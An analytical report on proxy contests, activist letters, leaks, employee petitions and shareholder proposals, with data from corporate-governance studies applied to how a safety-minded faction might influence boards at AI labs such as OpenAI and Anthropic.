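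Who the shareholders are matters almost as clearly. Index funds and other passive funds were 9 to 10 percentage points less likely than actively managed funds to support dissidents. The gap fell to 4.4 points when BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were excluded. Vanguard's funds supported at least some of the dissident's candidates 16.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the funds of Gabelli, the fund family most sympathetic to dissidents.

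Dissidents seem to consider this when they choose a target. If a company's shareholders were one standard deviation friendlier to dissidents than average, the odds of a voted contest rose by 28%. This makes it hard to isolate how much friendly shareholders affect the result, because they may also attract better challengers.

Dissidents who seek a minority of seats also tend to do better than those who seek control. John Pound found this in a 1988 study that Thomas and Tricker reviewed, and Sidley's figures show the same pattern. Shareholders may fear that someone who wants the whole board intends to run the company for private benefit. But the evidence that seeking fewer seats causes the better results is weaker than this consistency suggests, since people who try to take over a company probably differ in other ways from people who want one seat.

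Dissidents win much more often when a proxy adviser supports them, but that support may cause only part of the difference. Dissidents won 69.4% of the contests in which ISS supported at least one of their candidates and 25.3% of the rest. Brav and colleagues treated that gap of 44 percentage points as an upper limit on ISS's influence, because ISS and its clients look at the same companies and often reach the same view independently. An earlier study by Alexander and colleagues, also in Thomas and Tricker's review, estimated that a recommendation for the dissident raised its chance of winning by 29.5 points after adjusting for other predictors. Such adjustments can't account for everything that both ISS and the voters noticed.

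The 44-point gap is a poor guide to how much a recommendation matters now, because these estimates come from a period when proxy advisers had a more secure position. In December 2025 a presidential order called for closer scrutiny of the industry, and Florida and Texas have sued both ISS and Glass Lewis. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo say they will stop relying on outside recommendations. Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard voting policy in 2027 and offer clients a choice of policies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each split their voting staff into two teams, although Crozier and colleagues found that the two teams often still vote alike. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore judged that proxy advisers were still influential in 2026 but less decisive.

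The evidence on the dissident's stake and record is more mixed. Pound found that dissidents with more shares did better. Brav and colleagues found that hedge funds and dissidents with a credible record got more support than other challengers, but the number of past campaigns made no clear difference. In Harris's sample, winning dissidents spent an average of about $731,000 and losing dissidents about $469,000, while the incumbents' spending had no significant relationship with the result. Spending may win votes, but dissidents who expect to win also have more reason to spend.

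Incumbents also seem to start with an advantage. Yair Listokin studied 97 contests from 2000 to 2006 and examined how share prices moved after close votes. His regression predicted that shares would be worth 5.9% less after a narrow win for management than after a narrow win for the dissident, though the estimate was only weakly significant. Shareholders who are almost evenly divided presumably think the two sides about equally good, so a narrow win for either should hardly move the price. The gap therefore suggests that votes lean towards the board, provided that the stock market judged the candidates correctly.

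### What carries over to AI labs

In a typical proxy contest, the insiders and the dissident each hold a minority of the shares, so the other shareholders decide the outcome. The founders who control the parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI can win a vote without anyone else's support. Bad results or an ISS recommendation against them might embarrass them, but could not make them lose.

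Dissidents occasionally win a seat at a controlled company, as at Ingles Markets, which Saffari described as one. But without the controlling owner's consent, a challenger can win only if the company's rules reserve some seats for other shareholders. Anthropic's rules reserve none, because its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can together fill every seat.

Poor performance probably matters at private labs too, since investors with the right to fill board seats can use those seats against a leader who is losing their money. But a safety-motivated faction can make little use of this at a lab that is growing quickly, especially if the faction wants to slow the growth. In Fos's data, contests over business strategy or undervalued shares benefited shareholders most, while contests over governance did not raise the company's value. Brav and colleagues found that mutual funds were more likely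 to support a dissident's full list of candidates when the share price had responded well to its campaign. A challenge based on safety might therefore struggle even at a listed lab where ordinary shareholders could decide the result.

Knowing who the voters are is even more important when there are few of them. Four trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and the nonprofit's 11 board members do so at OpenAI. Proxy advisers have no role in either group, and averages from thousands of mutual funds are of little use in predicting how a particular trustee would vote. Modest demands probably have an advantage with these voters too, because adding one director is easier to accept than replacing the chief executive, but the statistics support this only by analogy.

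How often proxy contests settle is the most misleading part of the record for anyone hoping to change a lab. Activists at ordinary companies get seats without a vote largely because, as Sidley pointed out, both sides are thinking about how a vote might go. A founder with a majority of the votes can't lose an election, so a challenger needs some other threat to get a settlement, such as staff leaving. Data on proxy contests don't show how well such threats work.

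## What letters, leaks and timing do: studies of campaign communication

A challenger without enough votes has to persuade the people who have them, or put pressure on the other side in public. Researchers can study how shareholders do this because both sides in a US proxy contest must file their campaign material with the SEC. Employees don't have to file their open letters, so most of what we know about those letters comes from individual cases.

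### Presenting before management does

*Communications in Proxy Contests* (Yazhou Ellen He, 2019) covers 5,116 filings from 138 US contests that went to a vote between 2009 and 2015, excluding fights over mergers. The average dissident owned 11% of the shares. Half of the dissidents won, meaning they achieved at least one stated goal, such as a board seat.

For each contest, Yazhou He counted the dissident's letters and slides and noted whether it had set up a website or used lawsuits, posters or videos. Software scored the text for analytical and emotional tone. Yazhou He looked more closely at the investor presentations, slide decks in which each side sets out its whole case. This meant sorting the dissidents' complaints into four kinds (performance, governance, leadership and executive pay), counting the slides about future plans, and recording whether the dissident named any outside supporters.

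At least one side gave a presentation in 112 of the contests. The paper's averages imply that dissidents won 40 of the 55 contests in which they presented first and 19 of the other 57. But in 26 of those 57, the dissidents never gave a presentation, so some of the gap may come from presenting at all rather than from presenting first.

The best-known result is that presenting before management raises a dissident's chance of winning by 55 percentage points. This estimate adjusts for the content of the slides, ISS's recommendation, and the company's size, profits, valuation, share returns and institutional ownership. It comes from a probit model, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with 14 explanatory variables and only 67 contests. Probit estimates can be too large when there are so few cases for each variable. The effect is smaller in the simpler linear model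 in the paper's appendix.

| Contests included | Number | Probit estimate (points) | Linear estimate (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The dissident presented | 67 | 55 | 33 |
| Either side presented | 87 | 25 | 20 |
| Both sides presented | 61 | 64 | 37 |
| Both presented within six days of each other | 36 | 33 | 27 |

Dissidents who present early may simply be better prepared, which would explain their advantage. Another plausible explanation is that shareholders with little time give most of their attention to the first presentation and judge the second against it, which psychologists call anchoring.

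The contests in the last row, where the two sides presented within six days of each other, help to separate these explanations. The two sides had made about the same number of filings and had decks of similar length, so neither looked better prepared, but the first to present still had an advantage. The SEC's web logs also fit the attention explanation. The first presenter's slides had drawn more visits than the other side's in 74% of the contests it won and 36% of those it lost. Individual investors, who probably have less time for campaign material than professional fund managers, owned an average of 46% of the shares where the first presenter won and 29% where it lost.

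Other explanations remain possible. Management tended to present first at profitable companies, where it had a better chance of winning anyway. The regressions adjust for profits but can't adjust for disarray that made management present late. Visits to the SEC's website include those by journalists and analysts, and people may read more of the stronger side's material. Adjusting for ISS's recommendation may also hide part of the effect, because an early presentation could win ISS over. Going first probably helps. The linear estimates are a safer guide to how much, but they are still only associations.

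Winning dissidents' presentations had an average of 5.7 slides on their plans for the company, compared with 3.2 for losing dissidents. Support from a named third party, such as another investor or an analyst, was associated with a 36-point higher chance of winning (25 in the linear model). Letters and websites had no clear relationship with winning once the regressions controlled for the presentations, although the abstract also lists them among the effective strategies. Letters were more closely linked to ISS's support. Dissidents who got that support had sent an average of four letters beforehand, compared with 2.3 for those who didn't.

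These contests predate the universal proxy card, and fewer campaigns now last long enough for the two sides to publish competing presentations. Public campaigns lasted an average of 16.5 days in the second quarter of 2025, compared with almost six months in 2021, according to Diligent figures in *When Should Boards Fight* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

### What public letters achieve

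Levit (2018) pointed out that most research on activism looks at actions outsiders can see, such as proxy contests. When private talks succeed, there is usually no letter to study, so published letters come disproportionately from disputes where private talks failed.

McDonough and Schoenfeld (2018), in *Voluntary Disclosures by Activist Shareholders*, searched more than 15,000 news articles and found 264 open letters from 2012 to 2014. Activists released them an average of 57 days after announcing their campaigns. Over the three days around a letter's release, the target's shares rose 2.4% more than the market. For example, the investment firm Starboard argued in a 5,299-word letter to the packaging company MeadWestvaco that the company could save $160 million on overheads, while management was aiming for at most $62.5 million. MeadWestvaco's shares beat the market by 7.4%.

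McDonough and Schoenfeld then paired 203 campaigns that had a letter with 203 that didn't, matching them by industry and company value. Activists with a letter were 25 percentage points more likely to win a proxy contest, 11 points more likely to get a board seat and 36 points more likely to have a demand about governance or strategy met. McDonough and Schoenfeld warned against reading these gaps as the effect of the letters, because activists probably publish when they already expect to succeed. They also didn't match campaigns by what each activist wanted. Activists seeking board seats have more reason to write to shareholders than those seeking a bigger dividend, and only activists who start a proxy contest can win one.

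*Dear CEO and Board*, by Matthias Brauer and colleagues, examined 475 US campaigns from 2007 to 2019 and found that activists whose letters had a more confident tone succeeded more often. The link was weaker for activists who had won before. Brauer argues in ResponseSource's *Adopting a confident tone makes activist investors more successful* that other shareholders know little about an activist's competence and take confidence as a sign of it. But activists with better evidence also have more reason to sound confident, so the evidence may be what persuades people, rather than the tone.

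There is less evidence on specific arguments. Starboard's letter is only one example, and the plans and endorsements associated with winning in Yazhou He's data were in slides rather than letters. Activists do look for outside support. Nearly a third of their letters cite reports by brokers' analysts, according to Governance Intelligence's *Sell-side reports play important role in building case for activism, study suggests* (2022). They also write for particular readers. *Do Activists Align with Larger Mutual Funds?* (Jha, 2024) used past votes to estimate what each target's largest institutional shareholders preferred, and found that campaigns whose messages matched those preferences more closely got more votes.

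A public letter might also make a board more stubborn, because giving way would be a public defeat. Boards do argue back. McDonough and Schoenfeld found that in the 90 days after a letter, companies filed 1.4 more press releases and 3.5 more additions to their proxy material than in the same months of the previous year. When the investor Carl Icahn attacked two of eBay's directors in a letter in February 2014, the company accused him of "mudslinging attacks" and defended keeping its payments business, PayPal. But seven months later it announced that it would split PayPal off, as Icahn had wanted.

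On average, publicity doesn't seem to prevent a settlement. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Hedge Fund Activists Influence Target Firms* reported that boards were more likely to settle when more analysts followed the company, which made the campaign more visible, and when the chair was up for election. They were less likely to settle when directors were over 70 and had less reason to worry about their reputations. But analyst coverage is a rough measure of publicity, and it doesn't show whether a particular board would have conceded sooner in private.

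### What happens when information leaks

Coffee, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Activist Directors and Agency Costs*, studied 475 settlements from 2000 to 2015 that put an activist's nominees on a board, to see whether the company's news then began to leak to the stock market. They measured leakage as the fraction of a price movement that happens before the official announcement. If a share costs $10 five days before the news, $11 the day before and $12 on the day, half of the rise came early, so leakage is about 50%.

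The researchers compared the change in leakage at companies that had settled with activists with that at similar companies, over roughly the four months before and after the new directors gained access to the boardroom. Leakage rose by 25 to 27 percentage points more at the companies that had settled. People usually quote this figure, and *How Does Settling With an Activist Impact Shareholder Returns?* (2025), on the Harvard forum, repeated it six years later. It comes from a model that excludes awkward cases, such as those where the price first moved the wrong way. The researchers' primary model includes them and gives an increase of 7.5 points. Over a full year, they found no significant increase.

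The paper attributes the leakage to directors who worked for the activist fund. Yet in the primary model, leakage rose 7.6 points where such an employee joined the board and 7.3 points where only outsiders did. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 0.3 points. The finding on confidentiality clauses is no firmer. Settlements without such a clause had more leakage in the main comparisons, but less when compared with companies that activists had targeted without reaching a settlement.

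Becht (2019), critiquing the paper, suggested that activist directors may affect what news there is to announce rather than leak it. For example, they may bring about more mergers, and share prices tend to move before merger announcements whoever is on the board. Managers might also be passing information to friendly funds in return for support. Becht stressed that the study has no direct evidence of who leaked. Coffee and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection by comparing companies that settled with activists to companies that activists had targeted without settling. Leakage still rose 11 points more at the companies that settled. But an activist director could affect a company's news more than an activist without a board seat, so the comparison doesn't rule out Becht's explanation.

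Whatever the source, investors seemed to expect trouble. After an activist's nominee joined the board, the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares widened. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do. McDonough and Schoenfeld found that the gap narrowed slightly after activists' open letters. Both letters and leaks bring new information into the market, but a leak gives some people an advantage because it doesn't reach everyone at once, as a letter does.

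Activists may also tip off allies before a campaign begins. Advance notice is valuable because the share price usually jumps when an activist discloses its stake on a form called a 13D. The form used to be due within ten days of the stake passing 5%, but since 2024 it has been due within five business days.

*Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* (2022) matched visits to the SEC's database with the internet addresses of investment firms. It identified firms that repeatedly downloaded documents about a particular activist's targets in the days before that activist's filings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) gives an anonymized example. On 3 October 2015, an activist made its last purchase before filing. The next day, another hedge fund downloaded the target's accounts, after showing no interest in the company for months. The activist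 filed on 12 October, and the target's shares rose 7% the day after.

An ally who buys before the jump makes a profit, and the activist gains a friendly voter. The activist in that example later won proxy fights in several campaigns that followed the same pattern. But one of the researchers, in Inside UNI's *Ten Days for Trading*, called suspicious downloads relatively infrequent, and a download doesn't prove that anyone passed on a secret. Cetemen (2026), in *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism*, used a mathematical model to show that one activist can draw in another through trades alone, without any agreement. This is harder to square with a firm's repeated downloads before the same activist's filings, unless the firm has learned to recognise that activist's trading.

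All of these studies measure leaks to traders. Lab staff who pass internal messages to a journalist, as people at OpenAI have done, usually want to influence colleagues or the public, and nobody has a comparable measure of how well that works.

### Letters from employees

No study seems to compare a large sample of employee petitions with similar disputes in which nobody organised one. Well-known cases show what can happen, but not how often, because the press is more likely to report petitions that are large or successful.

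In April 2018, The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Some staff resigned, and in June Google told employees it would not renew the contract. In 2019, more than 8,000 Amazon employees signed a public letter asking for a stronger climate plan. That September, the day before a planned walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. The same year, more than 500 employees of the furniture retailer Wayfair asked it to stop selling to a contractor that ran migrant detention centres. Wayfair refused, and staff walked out.

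These letters asked for policy changes, so the two successes were concessions. The number of signatures alone explains little about the outcomes. Resignations or a walkout added pressure at Google and Amazon, but Wayfair's staff also walked out and lost.

When employees sign by name, colleagues and outsiders can check who has joined and how senior they are, but the employer can also retaliate more easily. Amazon dismissed two of the climate campaign's leaders in 2020, saying they had broken company policies. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints, found merit in the claim that the dismissals were illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled in 2021. US labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and conditions, but it excludes managers, and its protection is less certain when the complaint is about what the company sells.

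In October 2021, Google and Amazon employees published a letter in The Guardian against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. They stayed anonymous, saying they feared retaliation. They reported more than 90 signatures at Google and more than 300 at Amazon, but readers could not verify these totals. Both companies kept the contract. Anonymity may have weakened the letter, but the signers were also a tiny share of the staff, and we can't tell from one case which explains the outcome. Organisers can get some of the benefit of names without publishing them by asking a lawyer or journalist to verify the list.

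### What to expect at AI labs

If presenting first helps because people have limited attention, it should help most when hundreds or thousands of lab employees have to take sides within days, and less with Anthropic's four trustees, who can question both sides at length. If presenting first helped just as much with the trustees, preparation would be the better explanation.

Reasons backed by details people can check, such as dates, documents and the name of an outside reviewer, should also hold support for longer than a general statement that trust has broken down. OpenAI's board gave staff almost no such details in its brief statement about Altman's dismissal in November 2023. A safety-motivated faction probably needs them more than an established activist does, because it has no record of past campaigns to point to. A confident tone may help at first, but a claim that turns out to be wrong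 would damage the faction's credibility.

Granovetter's threshold model implies that organisers of a petition should show colleagues the number of signatures early, because a public total of 30 may persuade the thirty-first person to sign. But directors who see that total also learn that they can safely wait. A sensible compromise is to keep the count inside the company until it is large enough to worry the board. If this reasoning is right, petitions that start with a large, verified group should grow faster than those that start with a few names, even when the causes are about equally popular.

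Even accurate leaks are likely to reduce trust in the leaker's side. Managers who suspect a safety team will probably show it fewer documents and invite it to fewer meetings. Since real authority depends on information, a leak could bring a day of headlines but weaken the faction's directors for months. Outsiders can test part of this prediction by checking whether a lab restricts access to information after a leak, and for whom.

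### When the people who know can't say

Directors often can't publish the evidence that would make their case. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, imposes a duty of confidentiality on directors. Coffee and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which a Delaware court found that a director breached the duty of loyalty by giving confidential information to an investor, though the court later vacated the decision. They also cite an article co-written by a Delaware judge that argues directors are probably allowed to share what they learn with the fund that nominated them. By analogy, directors elected by Anthropic's trust might be able to brief its trustees, but the argument does little to justify telling employees or a newspaper.

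A majority of the board can usually have the company publish a statement, a power that a director in the minority lacks. Even a majority has reasons to say little. It may have promised confidentiality to the staff who complained, it could lose the legal privilege that protects its lawyers' advice, and the dismissed executive might sue for defamation. The executive's supporters can meanwhile praise the company's results without revealing any secrets. Staff may then conclude that the board had no good reasons for the dismissal, when it has reasons it can't publish.

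Researchers have even less freedom, because their contracts normally forbid them to disclose confidential information. Whistleblower laws generally protect reports to regulators better than interviews with journalists, so a researcher may be able to inform an official but not to answer a colleague's questions in public. Labs have also dismissed people for alleged disclosures.

Settlements between companies and activists very often include a non-disparagement clause, which bars the activist from criticising the company in public while the agreement lasts. A safety-motivated faction that accepted a board seat on those terms would gain information but could not use it in a public campaign against the lab.

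Directors who plan to dismiss a chief executive can reduce the problem by first asking an outside law firm to write a summary that is safe to publish, getting witnesses' consent to disclose specific facts, and briefing the regulators who are entitled to see the rest. These steps take time and require telling more people about the plan, which raises the risk that the chief executive will hear of it and speak first.

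## Shareholder campaigns fought for social aims

Most dissidents in proxy contests want a higher share price, and so do most of the shareholders who vote. Campaigners who want a company to pollute less or treat workers better have to persuade the same voters, and they usually own very little of the company. Such campaigners won a major contest at the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021, largely by making a financial argument.

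### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a newly founded investment firm, began its public campaign in December 2020 with about 0.02% of Exxon's shares, worth roughly $40 million. The firm wanted a more diversified business, executive pay that served shareholders and a better climate plan, according to InvestmentNews' *Exxon activist wins historic board seats* (2021). It nominated four candidates for the 12-member board.

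Exxon was vulnerable on financial grounds. It had lost $22.4 billion in 2020, and its shares had lagged for years. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) noted that the company had issued more debt that year than it paid out in dividends and share buybacks, and that few of its directors had executive experience in oil and gas. Engine No. 1's candidates filled that gap. Kaisa Hietala had led a Finnish refiner's renewable fuels business, Alexander Karsner was a former US assistant secretary of energy, and Gregory Goff had run an oil refiner, so a shareholder with no interest in the climate could still want him on the board.

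The Californian teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, supported the campaign from the start, and other large public pension funds joined later. ISS recommended three of the four candidates, and Glass Lewis recommended two. BlackRock, which held 6.6% of the shares, voted for three of the candidates, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*. Vanguard voted for some of them, and the two firms together held about 14%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021).

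Just before the meeting, Exxon promised to add two directors with energy and climate experience. During the meeting it called a recess and looked for more votes. The first count, on 26 May 2021, gave Engine No. 1 two seats, and Argus Media reported a week later that Karsner had won a third. Engine No. 1 won with less than 0.1% of the shares, while the smallest winning stake for an activist hedge fund since at least 2013 had been 0.6%, according to data cited by Nordot. Trian had lost at DuPont with a far larger stake, so the size of a dissident's stake seems to matter less than which other shareholders support it.

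### What Exxon did afterwards

Some of Exxon's later decisions fit the view that the new directors changed the company. By the end of 2021, it had raised its planned spending on low-carbon projects from $3 billion through 2025 to $15 billion through 2027. In January 2022, it set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. All three directors were still on the board in 2024.

Other decisions suggest that little changed. The 2050 goal left out emissions from the fuel that Exxon's customers burn, which make up most of the total. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, far more than its low-carbon budget. It sued two investors in January 2024 to keep their emissions proposal off the ballot, and continued the case for months after they withdrew the proposal. In December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon spending for 2025 to 2030 from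 $30 billion to $20 billion.

Chevron offers a rough comparison. It lost no seats to a dissident, yet in 2021 it too raised its low-carbon budget and adopted a net-zero goal for its oil and gas production. Exxon might therefore have done much the same without Engine No. 1. The view that the campaign changed little looks stronger on climate, although it is hard to know which projects the new directors talked the board out of.

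Engine No. 1 won a concession from Exxon but not control. Darren Woods remained chief executive, and the other nine directors were the company's own candidates. Engine No. 1's supporters had also voted for different reasons. When oil prices rose in 2022 and Exxon made record profits, those who had wanted better returns got them and had no further reason to press for the climate part of the programme. A safety-motivated faction that wins votes by warning of financial losses could likewise lose support once the company is doing well.

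### Failures at McDonald's and Starbucks

In 2022 the investor Carl Icahn nominated two candidates for the board of McDonald's. He wanted the company to stop buying pork from suppliers that kept pregnant pigs in small crates, as it had promised in 2012 to do over ten years. Both candidates had experience of sustainable investing or food, but each got only about 1% of the votes. Icahn then dropped a similar contest at the supermarket chain Kroger.

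The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, nominated three former government officials to Starbucks's board in November 2023. It argued that the company's fight with its unionising baristas was damaging the brand. ISS and Glass Lewis supported the incumbents. In late February 2024 Starbucks and the baristas' union agreed to work on a framework for contracts, and the company extended some benefits and credit-card tipping to unionised shops. The coalition withdrew its candidates a week later, before the vote.

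| | ExxonMobil, 2021 | McDonald's, 2022 | Starbucks, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissident's holding | About 0.02%, or $40 million | 200 shares | 162 shares |
| Main argument | Poor returns and no plan for a shift away from oil | Cruelty to pigs and a broken promise | Cost of a labour dispute |
| Company's latest annual results | Record loss | Rising sales and profits | Record revenue |
| Proxy advisers | Both supported some dissidents | Both supported the board | Both supported the board |
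| Result | Three of four candidates won | About 1% of the votes | Withdrawn after a deal with the union |

Starbucks made a real concession, but the shareholder contest probably wasn't the only cause. Baristas had organised hundreds of shops, federal officials had brought many complaints against the company, and Starbucks had offered in December to restart talks. The baristas still had no contract at the end of 2025, and thousands had gone on strike.

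The dissidents held tiny stakes in all three companies, so stake size cannot explain why only the Exxon campaign won seats. Unlike the other two companies, Exxon had bad results, dissident candidates with skills its board lacked, and big investors who backed the dissidents. These factors probably reinforced one another, since large funds and proxy advisers look at results and candidates before choosing a side. Three cases are too few to separate the factors' effects, but statistics on ordinary proxy contests also show that poor results and friendly shareholders predict dissident wins.

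### Proposals that boards can ignore

A shareholder who can't afford a proxy contest can submit a proposal instead. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, anyone who has held at least $2,000 of a company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one can put a proposal of up to 500 words on the company's ballot. Most shareholders who do this ask for a report or a policy. Their proposals are usually non-binding because state law puts directors in charge of running the company, so a board may ignore even a proposal that passes.

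Boards do sometimes respond to these campaigns. In March 2023, 52% of Starbucks shareholder votes backed a proposal for an independent review of how the company treated workers' rights, and Starbucks published one that December. The best long-run example is proxy access, which lets long-standing shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. McRitchie (2026) wrote in *Lobby Day* that it spread from six companies to about 800. McRitchie campaigns for shareholder proposals, but the example is still good because boards had an obvious interest in resisting proxy access.

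Shareholder proposals rarely win a majority. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that among Russell 3000 companies, average support in the first half of 2026 was 24%, and 30 proposals passed. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal got a majority in 2025 or 2026.

### When outside shareholders cannot win

Suppose outsiders hold all 900 million of a company's ordinary shares, with one vote each, and its founder holds 80 million super-voting shares, with ten votes each. The founder has 800 million of the 1.7 billion votes. If the founder opposes a proposal, it needs more than 850 million votes to pass, or more than 94.4% of the outsiders' votes.

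If outsiders cast A votes and the founder casts F votes against a proposal, it passes only if more than (A + F) / (2A) of the outsiders' votes support it. If F is at least as large as A, the proposal fails even if the outsiders vote for it unanimously. Low turnout among outsiders makes this more likely because it reduces A. If a fifth of the outside votes in the example go unused, 720 million remain, fewer than the founder's 800 million.

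| Founder's super-voting shares | Founder's part of all shares | Outside votes needed, full turnout | Outside votes needed, 80% turnout |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 million | 2.2% | More than 61.1% | More than 63.9% |
| 50 million | 5.3% | More than 77.8% | More than 84.7% |
| 80 million | 8.2% | More than 94.4% | Impossible |
| 90 million | 9.1% | Impossible | Impossible |

Insiders at Alphabet and Meta have enough votes to defeat proposals that most other shareholders' votes favor. Alphabet's ordinary Class A shares carry 5.82 billion votes and its Class B shares, nearly all of which insiders hold, carry 8.36 billion, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). A proposal to give every share one vote got 31.1% in June 2026. Without the Class B votes, it would have got an estimated 95.9%. A similar proposal at Meta got 26.5%. *Meta AGM Results*, a post by the newsletter writer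 Mr. CorpGov, estimates that it would have got 85.2% without Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

Neither company publishes votes by class of share, so both estimates assume that insiders cast all their super-voting shares against the proposal. This assumption gives close to the highest possible figure for outside support, because if any insiders abstained or voted in favour, a smaller share of the outside vote must have supported the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* nevertheless calls the assumption conservative.

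### How shareholders have voted on AI

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Support was higher at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder. In December 2024, about 36% of votes there backed a request by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, for a report on the risks of how Microsoft obtains AI training data.

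The same group took its request to Alphabet and Meta. Others, including the environmental group As You Sow at Amazon (*Vote Yes*, 2026), asked how data centres would affect companies' climate goals. At Microsoft, an order of Catholic nuns led investors in asking whether the company's checks would detect customers using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) sets out their case.

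| Company | Sponsor or campaigner | Request | For, 2025 | For, 2026 | 2026 estimate without founder or insider votes |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alphabet | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on AI data | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Vancity Investment Management | Report on AI misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Trillium | Climate goals and data centres | 8.2% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
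| Alphabet | United Church of Canada's pension plan | AI oversight by the audit committee | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Inspire Investing | Report on AI's water use | – | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on AI data | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Amazon | As You Sow | Climate goals and data centres | 20.1% | 18.4% | No founder majority |
| Microsoft | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and others | Report on human rights checks | Over 26% | Vote due 8 December | No founder majority |

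The fall in average support exaggerates how much interest investors have lost. The data proposals made much the same request in 2026 as in 2025, and support for them hardly changed. The 2026 average also includes a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, which got 0.001%. A figure that small probably means that the proposal was raised at the meeting but never appeared on most shareholders' ballots, though Glass Lewis took it as a sign that investors are reluctant to override the board.

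Even without the founders' votes, none of the AI proposals at Alphabet or Meta would have passed. At Alphabet, outside shareholders gave the most support to the requests for reports on data, misinformation and climate goals. They gave less to the proposal on how the board should organise itself, and the least to the request for a report on water use. None of the proposals in the table asks a company to test a model before release or to delay one, so the votes are weak evidence of how investors would treat a demand that slowed development.

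The companies mostly replied that they already published enough. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and then cited it when opposing the request about the audit committee. A shareholders' lawsuit over Alphabet's antitrust troubles explains the new committee better than the proposals do, because Alphabet had already promised a committee of this kind that year to settle the suit. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits one proposal with some influence, based on the committee's creation and Alphabet's later use of it to oppose the request.

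Founders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. A company may exclude a repeated proposal if its latest vote was below 5% after one attempt, 15% after two or 25% after three or more. The data proposal at Alphabet received 12.2% on at least its second attempt, so the company may exclude it next time, although more than a third of outside votes may have supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts the proposal as eligible to return in 2027, but it applies the 15% threshold a year too late.

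### The rules in December 2026

Rule 14a-8 is still in force, but the SEC has largely stopped policing it and wants to abolish it. For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, by Keel, May and Pustulka, explains that the staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest on 14 August 2026.

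Amazon's ballot shows the effect. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of those went to a vote. Shareholders can sue, though few people with $2,000 of shares can pay for a lawsuit. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* counted five such lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

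On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's own documents would then determine whether a proposal gets on the ballot. Texas already lets listed companies based there require proposers to hold $1 million or 3% of the voting shares. A second change would let management use shareholders' proxies to vote on proposals left off its ballot, except where a shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. The SEC would also end the type of filing that the investors at Microsoft used to publish their case.

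Comments on the SEC's proposed change closed on 20 November, and McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Opponents may ask a court to suspend the change (Webb and Gambetta 2026, *SEC shareholder proposal changes*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The change would not stop a dissident from nominating directors, because separate rules govern proxy contests.

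### Listed developers and labs about to list

The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (xAI's parent) can block any shareholder proposal and keep any dissident off the board. A vote can still show that most outside shareholders disagree with the founders, as the votes on equal voting rights at Alphabet and Meta did, but both companies have kept their share structures.

Microsoft and Amazon are the large AI developers where a campaign like Engine No. 1's could work. It would need a financial case, which is hard to make when both companies have been growing quickly. An AI accident that caused one of them heavy losses might provide that case, but the campaign would then come after the harm it was meant to prevent. Winning board seats at Amazon would also give a faction little influence over Anthropic, because Amazon's large stake there carries no vote in ordinary elections.

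At Anthropic, the founders and the trust fill every board seat, so outside shareholders can seek change only through proposals. Someone who bought shares in the November 2026 offering could not file a proposal under the present federal rule until November 2027, and the rule may be gone by then. OpenAI's future shareholders have a better opportunity before it lists, while the company still wants their money. They could ask it to guarantee in its bylaws that shareholder proposals will go on the ballot, which would protect them if the federal rule changed. But Anthropic's record offering gave new shareholders almost no say, so OpenAI may find enough buyers without offering them more.

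## OpenAI, November 2023: how the board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

In November 2023, nobody at OpenAI had the kind of voting power that protects the founders of Alphabet and Meta, and a majority of the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, four of them announced that they had dismissed Sam Altman. He got his job back less than five days later, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

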